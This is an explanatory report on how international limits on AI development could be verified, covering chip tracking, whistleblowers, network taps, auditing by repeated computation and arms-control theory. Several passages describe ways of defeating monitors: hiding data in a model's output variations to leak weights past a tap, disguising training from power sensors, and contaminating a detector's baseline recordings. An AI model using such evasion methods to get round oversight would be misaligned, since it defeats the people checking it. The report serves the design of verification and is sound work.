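Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts is based on about one kilowatt per chip. Over thirty days the cluster uses about 10 million kilowatt-hours and, at 40% utilisation, performs about 10²⁵ operations, or roughly 10¹⁸ per kilowatt-hour. An analyst with the meter readings could estimate how much computation the site had performed, but only roughly, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. The readings wouldn't show what the chips had been doing.

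Fourteen megawatts is a lot for an office building but ordinary for industry. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. That average is more than five times the cluster's demand, and the largest mines reach 500 megawatts. Paper mills, smelters and chemical plants also draw steady power around the clock. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because the estimate omits many Chinese and company-owned sites.

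| Chips | Power at 1.4 kW each | Ordinary sites with similar demand | Does the project stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | A large cryptocurrency mine | Yes, unless the owner makes a great effort to hide it |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | Hundreds of data centres, some factories and large campuses | Probably as a data centre, but not as an AI project |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | A hospital | Hardly |
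| 100 | 140 kW | Millions of mid-sized commercial buildings | No |

Epoch warns that its survey is more likely to miss data centres below 100 megawatts, so the 14-megawatt cluster could easily be missing from public lists. An intelligence agency would have to pick it out of several hundred candidates, using utility records that the other state may keep secret. A site that generates its own power might not appear in those records.

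### Chips, customs and money

Analysts can also start from the number of chips manufactured and try to find out where they went. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but its map of data centres covers only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips would fill a hundred clusters of 10,000, though nothing suggests a single owner has them. If an agreement put every new chip under control from the factory onwards, intelligence agencies would only have to search for the older ones.

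Customs records can show that a region is importing far more chips than its declared data centres need. But the importer may have an innocent reason, such as replacing worn-out chips or stocking up before a tariff. The records also leave out computing power that a company rents abroad and chips made and used in the same country. The second gap matters more as China's own chip industry grows.

Banks can report unusual payments made to chip makers, although a buyer can disguise its purchases by making them through other companies. In one American case from the early 2010s, a bank's report exposed an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized more than $100 million. Wasil and colleagues also point to the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks arms exports before and after shipment to confirm that they reach the declared buyer and are used only as permitted. A similar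 programme for chips would help officials tell diversions from false alarms, but they would need access to the buyer.

### Messages, informants and publications

Intercepted communications can reveal what a building is for. A message might give the date of a training run, and an agency that broke into a laboratory's network could read the code. But engineers joke, exaggerate and discuss projects that never go ahead, so a message about a forbidden run doesn't prove that one took place. There is also much less to intercept if a project's machines are kept off outside networks.

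Automatic searches for suspicious network activity have a poor record. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which includes interviews on how to detect AI systems that escape human control, quotes a security engineer on years of attempts to flag abnormal behaviour by servers and browsers: "we never really succeeded at that". Another interviewee had more confidence in monitoring traffic to companies that run models for customers. That might expose a rogue program that uses a commercial service, but a state that runs a model on its own chips would produce no such traffic.

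Breaking into a network is also dangerous because the victim can't easily tell whether an intruder came to read files or to prepare sabotage. Sisson and Jiang worried about the same confusion when they proposed limits on AI-enabled cyberattacks.

Human informants can report what a government intends, which photographs can't show. Large AI projects employ many people who might become informants. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors that developers named for three models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many suppliers, builders and maintenance staff. But informants can lie. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories that didn't exist, and the US government used his story in its case for invading Iraq in 2003.

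Publications sometimes reveal details of AI training that satellites can't detect. In July 2025, researchers at Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company under American sanctions, published a paper saying they had trained an image-analysis model on 16 Nvidia A800 chips. The A800 is weaker than the H100, so the group would fall below the 16-H100 limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. Chang Guang also sold Iran a satellite that Iran reportedly used in strikes on American bases. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* cautions that the satellite sale doesn't mean Iran received the model. Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit* adds that a company can copy and transfer a trained model without moving any hardware.

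Analysts can also learn from what researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and correctly suspected work on a bomb. The same reasoning would raise many false alarms about AI, because companies also stop publishing to protect their products. Hiring records are similarly ambiguous, since several specialists who leave their jobs at about the same time may have joined a secret state project or an unannounced start-up.

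### Treaty protection for outside monitoring

Because the Soviet Union resisted on-site inspection, the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on national technical means, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts. In SALT I, the 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences, the parties promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or impede them by deliberate concealment, though they did not have to change their existing construction practices. Treaties from SALT I to New START authorised national technical means and prohibited interference with them, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

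The ban on interference would carry over to AI fairly easily, since jamming a satellite is the same act whatever the satellite photographs. The ban on concealment would be harder to adapt. It would need an exception for normal construction, since every data centre has a roof, and negotiators would have to define what counts as concealment, such as burying a large cluster, disguising its cooling plant or falsifying its electricity records. They could also require owners of large sites to leave their cooling equipment uncovered, much as the 1991 START treaty let each party ask the other to display mobile missile launchers in the open.

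Communications would be harder to open to monitoring. The 1979 SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted the encryption of data that missiles transmit during test flights. A data centre's traffic includes customers' bank details and medical records, so no government could agree to leave it unencrypted. Governments would also refuse to leave their networks open to foreign hackers or to stop hunting for spies. An AI treaty therefore probably wouldn't protect hacking and spying, even if both sides went on using them.

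### Whistleblowers and interviews

An agreement could make it legal for whistleblowers to report breaches. Unlike informants, who work secretly for a foreign state, whistleblowers act on their own initiative. The usual model is the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The programme accepts anonymous reports, prohibits retaliation and pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. It has paid more than $2 billion since 2010, including $83 million to three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money.

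Those three people reported a company to an American regulator. An engineer who reported a secret government project to foreign inspectors could face a charge of treason, and prosecutors might describe the reward as payment for spying. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, since the state could punish relatives who stayed behind. Anonymity helps less when few people know the secret. If only twelve people knew about a hidden cluster, the authorities would have only twelve suspects once someone reported it.

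A government might also prevent employees from reaching a secure channel. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, which would also make it less suspicious for any one employee to meet an inspector. They also propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer declared, because people can't report a false declaration without knowing what it says. These arrangements need the host's cooperation, though a foreign government can offer asylum and a secure channel without it.

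Interviews can also expose a breach when nobody intends to reveal it, for example if two engineers give different accounts of the same month. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. The parties could protect trade secrets by agreeing on a narrow set of questions beforehand. Scher suggests the researcher's home state might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a researcher is unlikely to report a state project with an official watching. Before the 2003 invasion, UN inspectors in Iraq had the right to question scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. At first the scientists they approached refused to speak without an Iraqi official present, and no interviews took place outside the country.

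The chance that someone reports a breach depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5%, an illustrative figure, the chance is about 76% for 287 people but under 10% for 20. A state would also choose loyal people and watch them closely, and many of them might not know that the project was illegal, so the real chances could be much lower.

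Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work as three separate layers of verification. They say each might detect a violation by itself, but they call the effectiveness of all three unclear. They regard satellite images and open sources only as supplements, because a determined state could get round them. Koopmanschap and Barten rely more on satellites, mainly for sites that nobody has tried to hide. The methods also reinforce each other, because a state that hides a data centre from satellites needs more contractors and engineers, any of whom might talk.

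### Research that needs few chips

A ban on research is the hardest limit to monitor from outside. Scher, who also led the work on the Institute's draft agreement, examines how governments could verify such a ban, but not what it should forbid. He cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, eight chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. About half the methods took less than around 10²¹ FLOP of total computation, which eight chips can perform in under four days. The draft agreement would require developers to declare a training run only at ten times that amount. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

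Two things make the search less hopeless. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the best models eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect. Relatively few people have the necessary skills, and most of them would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce effort on such research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative. It is also of little use for judging a secret state project, because the project's members would be following their government's orders.

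The paper lists 28 possible mechanisms, many of which apply to laboratories and chips that their owners have declared. For secret projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best. He also suggests that leaders publicly state that secret AI work is a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered it. This would be easy to do and might encourage an engineer with doubts to come forward, but a leader who said this could still order the work privately.

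Some of the other ideas are more troubling. In a sting operation, officials would pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who accepted. If they did this abroad, the host government could easily take it for espionage. Scher would also fund research into lie detection, though he acknowledges that scientists haven't shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. They have the stronger case, since a security service could use the inspectors' technology to question dissidents. Scher also warns that governments could use several of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

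False alarms would also be common. A researcher who stops publishing and buys a few chips might be breaking the ban or starting a medical company. Even with a complete record of the experiments, countries might disagree about whether the ban covered them.

Automating AI research would weaken monitoring methods that depend on people. At present, a secret project needs both chips and skilled researchers, any of whom might defect. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A violator could then run many copies of a capable model on hidden chips with very few people. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with such projects and to report them, though a violator could remove that training.

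The best chance of catching such a project might come when the violator tried to use its results. Turning a new method into a leading model would probably require thousands of chips, and the violator might try to use a declared data centre. Inspectors could check the training code there for undisclosed methods, but only if the other government let them see the code.

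## Monitoring with the other side's consent

A host that admits inspectors to a declared data centre can show them what satellites cannot photograph, such as serial numbers, network traffic and records of what the chips computed. No two rival governments are known to have checked AI this way, but engineers have described most of the steps. Suppose the host owns the cluster of 10,000 H100 chips from the earlier examples and has promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

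### Declaring and counting the chips

The host begins by giving a joint technical body a list of its chips, with the type, serial number and location of each, and a schedule of its planned training runs and other work. The list commits the host to details that inspectors can compare with manufacturers' sales records, though it proves nothing on its own. Inspectors will ask about any chip that left the factory but appears on no one's list. A registry is cheap, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one.

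Inspectors then visit the building, match the chips to the list, set up cameras and seal the server cabinets. Governments could begin such visits immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a November 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. Matching the chips to the list shows that the declared chips are in the building, and the cameras and seals make it hard to remove them unnoticed. The host has to trust the inspectors not to study anything else, and the inspectors have to trust that nobody has copied a seal or fed a camera old pictures. The main drawbacks are the expense of the inspectors' salaries and the host's loss of privacy.

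A broken seal could mean cheating or ordinary maintenance. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use Meta's records from training Llama 3 to estimate that hardware fails unexpectedly once per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate the cluster would have about five failures a day, and a technician might have to break a seal to fix each one. Inspectors would need to live nearby or agree on a routine for resealing.

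Chips could also prove their location remotely by answering signals from servers in known places. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond, so if the signal and reply take two milliseconds in total, the chip can't be more than about 200 kilometres from the server. Its owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. The chip signs each reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. If the owner extracts that key, another machine at the declared site can answer while the chip works somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify* therefore predicts that remote checks will need more tamper-resistant chips, though such checks would spare the host a visit and might reveal only a rough location.

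### Recording what goes in and out

To help establish how the host uses the chips, Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a *network tap*, a device that intercepts traffic, on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. The tap computes a *hash* of the traffic, a short string that depends on every bit of the data but can't feasibly be used to reconstruct it. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the host stores the data. If inspectors later ask for a particular stretch of traffic, they can tell whether the host has altered it, because an altered version wouldn't match the hash.

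The host doesn't have to trust the inspectors' tap. A glass splitter gives the host a copy of everything the tap transmits, and the host can compare this copy with hashes it computes itself. The tap also overwrites the parts of each network message where the host could hide a signal, using random numbers that the two sides generate jointly. It then releases the messages on a fixed schedule, so their timing reveals very little.

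These hashes establish what crossed the cable. They don't stop the host from training a forbidden model inside the cluster, but they make it harder to get the model out unnoticed. Taps have to intercept all or almost all communication to be effective, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out. Inspectors would therefore also have to search for extra cables, radio transmitters and signals sent through the power lines. A gap in the stream of hashes would reveal a faulty or disabled tap, but a well-hidden transmitter might leave no sign.

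The host could also smuggle data through the tap itself. A language model's answers can vary slightly from run to run, and the host could choose among the variants to encode a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word), even if auditors later repeat the model's work. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the host could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. On the same assumptions, the 10,000-chip cluster would need about 46 days. This is a worst case, but the leak would be far larger than the others they expect to remain.

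Inspectors could limit traffic as well as record it. *Mechanisms to Verify* favours dividing a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections can carry a model's short answers but not the much heavier traffic of a large training run. Inspectors could enforce the limit without seeing any code, but it would become less effective as developers learned to train models across poorly connected sites.

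### Repeating a sample of the work

The host also keeps a log that accounts for the chips' time, so inspectors can check whether the unexplained time is enough for a violation. If inspectors can confirm 95% of the log for a month in which the cluster performs 10²⁵ FLOP, the other 5% could still contain about 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training. At that rate, a hidden run could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months. To rule out an undeclared run of 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval, inspectors would have to confirm 99.9% of the log.

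Auditors can't repeat all of a data centre's work, so they check records chosen at random. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, a sample of *k* records includes at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of catching a host that falsifies 0.1% of them. The sample doesn't have to grow with the total number of records, which makes this method practical at large sites. The formula assumes that auditors can recognise a false record. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

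*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Naci Cankaya, who also led the work on network taps, follows a single customer request through the process. The host enters the original data and settings into an isolated auditing room inside its own facility. Two machines, one trusted by the host and the other by the inspectors, each check the data against the earlier hash, repeat the computation and compare the result with the record. For a training run, auditors could start from a saved copy of the model and repeat the steps that led to the next saved copy.

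A match shows that the chips did the work the host claimed, at least for that record. Exact matches can be difficult to get because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different results. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference is already exactly repeatable with many software packages if the hardware, the software and the grouping of requests stay the same. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that makes inference exactly repeatable for a leading model, reportedly with little loss of speed. Exact repeatability would also prevent most of the leakage through the model's answers.

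If auditors repeat 0.1% of the cluster's work, each side needs a guarded room and roughly ten similar chips running all the time. Nobody has built such a monitoring system, but Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the 1% target would allow $3 million for this cluster.

The auditing could instead take place at a neutral site. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The host would send its data there in encrypted form, and neither side could read what the other had submitted. Inspectors could also test a model for dangerous abilities without showing the host their questions, which would make it harder to train the model to pass.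 But the host's secrets would have to leave its territory. Cankaya avoids this by keeping the auditing room in the host's building, but the host's main worry is then the inspectors' own machine. *Mechanisms to Verify* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and both designs need some version of it.

### When a check fails

Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the host can't produce data that match an earlier hash, it has failed the check outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the work or the settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the two auditing machines disagree, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins. When everything matches, the joint body might learn only which records the auditors checked.

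Most mismatches would probably be innocent. Cankaya's example is a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. If inspectors treated every such fault as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they accepted every excuse, a cheat could pass off a violation as a malfunction. Cankaya wants long testing beforehand to learn which faults are normal, and an agreed series of steps for disclosing more information when one occurs. In the draft, Cankaya leaves it to others to define those steps.

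MIRI's draft agreement requires owners to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors can't establish. Inspectors or approved devices then verify that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider shutdown the reliable last resort, since the operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. But they assess only technical feasibility. A government that could demand a shutdown after any inconclusive check could damage a rival's AI industry by being hard to satisfy.

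### Chips that report on their own work

Much of this equipment would be unnecessary if the chips themselves could produce a trustworthy record, or *attestation*, of what they had done. Some Nvidia chips already offer *confidential computing*, which keeps data secret from the machine's owner while the chip processes it and lets the chip sign a statement about the code it has loaded. Baker and colleagues think that security features inside chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method.

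Confidential computing protects a cloud company's customers reasonably well against ordinary snooping, but an inspector has to worry about a government that owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Nvidia excludes from its protection both advanced physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from signals such as power use. A state that defeated the protection could make a chip sign false statements, and the signatures would still look valid.

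One alternative is to add a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* listed this approach among those that still need research, together with remote off-switches and counters that measure a chip's FLOP. It classed most already feasible methods as tools for monitoring or administrative enforcement, and found that the methods a treaty would need most are still in development.

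### Three estimates of readiness

The three broadest studies of verification disagree about how soon governments could use these methods, partly because they start from different assumptions.

| Study | What it assumes | What governments could use now | What would take longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify* | Committed governments, and violators with a state's resources | Visits to count chips and install cameras | Most other methods, which need years of research |
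| Baker and colleagues | Rules that cover only work using thousands of advanced chips for months | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work | Monitoring by chips, network taps and sensors, after substantial research |
| Harack and colleagues | Large models trained across small, scattered sites; rapidly improving methods; secret military uses that a treaty also covers | Agreements to share knowledge, chips or other resources | Rules on computation in data centres, after up to five years of serious effort; rules on AI weapons only to a limited degree |

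Baker and colleagues' scheme has six layers, three that depend on people and three that are technical. The first technical layer uses security features inside the chips. The second uses network taps between chips, which could reveal a training run that never sends anything outside, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around each chip. The third combines sensors, such as power meters, with repeated computation. The sensors estimate how much work the chips did in total, and auditors check whether the declared work adds up to that amount. Baker and colleagues think that each technical layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed, but that states could probably get round all three today.

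Harack and colleagues reach a fairly optimistic conclusion even under the most pessimistic assumptions, mainly because they expect devices outside the chip to be quick to make. A new mechanism inside chips would need the cooperation of manufacturers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the new chips would take several years to make up much of the world's supply. Devices outside the chip might take only several months of concentrated work to design, build and install. But they also say that many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of recording network traffic at scale, so the shorter estimate seems to be a hopeful figure for a single device rather than a schedule for a working system.

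The assumption about scattered training also affects cost. If developers can train large models across many small sites, inspectors have to install equipment at those sites too. *Mechanisms to Verify* gives the example of several groups of around 5,000 chips that together carry out one large run. A scheme designed for a few huge data centres would then need many more auditing rooms and inspectors.

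The studies also share contributors, so they don't provide three independent opinions. Scher worked on *Mechanisms to Verify* and the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on the Oxford report and the six-layer scheme. The six-layer study drew on 18 expert interviews and appeared as a RAND working paper without formal peer review.

### What engineers had tested by late 2026

The most detailed published tests concern electrical sensors. One approach uses labelled recordings to teach a program to recognise when a model is being trained. The operator can disguise the training, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests four ways to do so: running the step that updates the model in small pieces, slowing the work down, mixing it with decoy inference, and diluting a lighter form of training that changes only a small part of the model.

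*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises two such tests. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current a chip draws and identified training with 97% accuracy in families of models their program hadn't seen. Detection fell to 48–88% when the operator diluted the lighter form of training, but a second test that looked for each update of the model raised it to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that the chips report themselves, which a dishonest owner might be able to falsify. They reached 98% with nine types of chip, but 43% against the most effective disguise.

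Kimpson, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, tried the opposite approach in a preprint of November 2026. He clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and trained a program to recognize the permitted work, inference and idling, and flag anything else. Over a day of testing, the program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the tests did not include an operator who adapts to the detector.

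One false alarm is too few to establish a rate. But if each of the 10,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would have to look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which a large training run would probably cause.

Kimpson also found a serious weakness in how the program learns. Inspectors have to record the permitted work on the host's chips, and the host can secretly run some training during the recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the program stopped detecting one kind of hidden training. It raised no extra false alarms and still detected undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't have exposed the problem. Inspectors would need to control what runs on the chips while they record, and perhaps repeat the recording without notice.

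Measuring the power of a whole data centre is less informative. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three methods of recognising training in modelled power readings. All three wrongly classified five other loads as training, including inference requests that arrived in regular bursts. One form of training scored much lower than those loads on two of the methods. A host could also run a decoy that performs every step of training and throws away the result. Power readings may therefore help auditors choose which recorded work to repeat, but they are weak evidence of a violation.

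Network taps are at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues have a design and a software simulation, which handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. They note that other engineers have built devices that clean traffic at that speed, and that financial and military networks already use most of the parts. But they acknowledge that nobody has tested the complete device, and they want security specialists to attack it.

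The closest thing to a test of a whole system is still at the planning stage. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, with a total of 16 H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded on them. The institute will plan attacks on the system without showing them to Lucid in advance, and the results will be published even if the system fails. The institute's independence in planning the attacks matters because Lucid develops verification products and has an interest in the system succeeding.

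The project would last 18 months. One of its targets is to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%. On the 10,000-chip cluster, a 10% error over a month is about 10²⁴ FLOP, the entire limit in MIRI's draft, so auditors would still have to repeat some of the work. Lucid Computing says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to extend it to 100,000 chips.

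Lucid also reports an assessment of the field by Amodo Design, which hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. Amodo sees significant progress on the algorithms for repeating and classifying work, but rates four areas as behind schedule: the security of the auditing machines, the reporting of results, the inspection of installed taps and the physical protection of sites. Attack tests on repeated computation had not begun.

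### Who would build and pay for the equipment

Beijing would suspect an American-made tap in a Chinese data centre of sending secrets to Washington, and Washington would suspect a Chinese-made one of producing false hashes. Opening the device would not resolve either suspicion, because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the distribution of impurities in its silicon. This added no parts, left the layout unchanged, and was hardly detectable even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

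Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could manufacture monitoring devices together in older factories, since a tap or sensor doesn't need the most advanced chips. Cankaya would avoid shared chips. Each side would supply its own processors and compare their results, and both would inspect only simple parts, such as splitters made of fused glass fibres. Either side could remove a splitter without warning and send it to a laboratory. Cankaya's approach looks more promising for the United States and China than a jointly trusted chip, but each side still needs to be confident that its own suppliers haven't been corrupted by the other.

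The early research is cheap. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration tap to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labour. Baker and colleagues name government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, as possible funders, and suggest that AI companies could volunteer for pilot projects. Universities, non-profits and small companies have produced much of the published work so far.

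Installing the equipment everywhere would cost far more, and whoever paid could influence the choice of supplier. If each side buys its own auditing machine, as Cankaya's design implies, neither has to accept the other's choice. Harack and colleagues add that governments can act alone to keep AI chips away from sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware. Future inspectors could then visit a data centre without passing anything the host would need to hide.

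## Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Moving AI chips away from military equipment would protect the equipment, but inspectors could still learn a lot from the chips. A large data centre holds several organisations' secrets, and an inspection that is harmless to one organisation may seriously harm another.

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | Who guards it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts | Run or modify the model without paying to train it | The developer, and the cloud company if the developer rents its chips |
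| Training methods | Train a comparable model with less computation | The developer, mostly by limiting which employees know them |
| Military and intelligence work | Learn what an agency is looking for and how to fool its software | The ministry or agency, through classification rules |
| Weaknesses of the site | Plan sabotage, a cyberattack or a missile strike | The operator and the domestic security service |
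| Mobilisation capacity | Estimate how much computing power the state could gather in a crisis, and how fast | Defence and economic ministries |
| Commercial and personal data | Steal trade secrets or put pressure on individuals | The customers, the cloud company and privacy regulators |

Baker and colleagues count any unauthorised access as a leak, even if the information never becomes public. By that standard, an inspectorate that secretly passed a company's model weights to a foreign competitor would have leaked them.

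Daley points out that the laboratories, cloud companies, chip makers and government agencies that would carry out an agreement have different secrets and incentives. A defence ministry might accept a device that exposes customers' data, and a company might agree to report its idle chips without considering what a foreign military could learn from that information. The total computing power a country could mobilise is probably the easiest secret to give away by accident, because no single company knows it.

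### Why arms control is rare

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so seldom agree to spend less. They argue that states often refuse inspections because the inspectors would learn much more than whether the host was cheating. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can always prove its honesty by allowing inspections.

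Their model has two states. State B may arm in secret, and state A may monitor B and reward it for holding back. In each period, arming costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If B tries and has not yet succeeded, A detects the attempt with probability *τ*. *S* is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most that A can offer as a reward. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A had caught and punished it. A benefit in the next period is worth a fraction *δ* of the same benefit today. An agreement can deter B from cheating if

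*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The right-hand side is what B expects to gain from an attempt to arm. The left-hand side is what B expects to lose, because A withdraws the reward when it detects the attempt or when B succeeds and reveals the weapon. The inequality sets a minimum for *τ*. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If A's satellites and spies already meet it, the two states can make an agreement without inspections.

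If B has to open itself to monitoring, inspections may show A how to attack B more effectively or help B's domestic enemies. The second condition, the security requirement, is therefore that B must not open itself so far that A would rather use this advantage than keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the minimum openness that satisfies A is no greater than the maximum that is safe for B.

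The theory implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would learn at once if B started arming, so A would be no worse off than without an agreement, and both would save money for as long as B complied.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that monitoring may miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain. The second is that B reveals a new weapon immediately to gain bargaining power. A state with a superior AI model might prefer to use it quietly, for espionage or further research. The other side would then have to detect the violation on its own, which raises the minimum level of monitoring the agreement needs.

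### A worked example

This simplified illustration of Coe and Vaynman's theory uses invented numbers. A state gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 100 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is *t*, its expected gain from cheating is 30(1 − *t*) − 100*t*. This falls to zero when *t* is 30/130, so deterring it requires a detection chance of at least about 23%.

Suppose that detection depends entirely on access, so *t* also measures the host's transparency. The host gains 10 from the agreement and loses 60*t*² from disclosure. The loss rises faster than transparency because the host opens its least sensitive rooms first. The host benefits overall as long as 60*t*² is below 10, or *t* is below about 0.41. Any level of transparency from 0.23 to 0.41 therefore deters cheating and leaves the host better off.

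At a more sensitive site, the host's loss from disclosure might be 200*t*². The host would then stop benefiting at about 0.22, just below the minimum for deterrence, so no level would both deter violations and benefit the host.

| Transparency *t* | Does it deter cheating? | Host's net benefit if disclosure costs 60*t*² | Host's net benefit if disclosure costs 200*t*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | No | 9.4 | 8.0 |
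| 0.24 | Yes | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.40 | Yes | 0.4 | −22.0 |
| 0.50 | Yes | −5.0 | −40.0 |

Engineers could save the agreement at the sensitive site by reducing what each inspection reveals, and intelligence agencies could also help. If satellites and informants alone had a 10% chance of catching a cheat, inspections would need only about a 15% chance of catching one they missed. At 200*t*², the host's loss from that much transparency would be a little over 4, well below the agreement's value of 10.

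### Battleships, missiles and palaces

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three rivalries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one. Limits on aircraft or soldiers would have required inspections, partly because a civilian factory could quickly switch to making bombers.

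France insisted on inspections to keep watch on Germany. Britain resisted, mainly because it feared inspectors would discover how weak it was. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and France would have had reason to doubt that promise if it had learned about the shortages. An AI power could have the same worry if its data centres were less reliable, or its chips scarcer, than others believed.

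The United States and the Soviet Union found a way round the problem in the 1980s. Satellites could easily miss intermediate-range missiles because they travelled on mobile launchers, so the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The Soviet leadership also reconsidered, concluding that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Exposing these would be embarrassing but would hardly change the balance of power.

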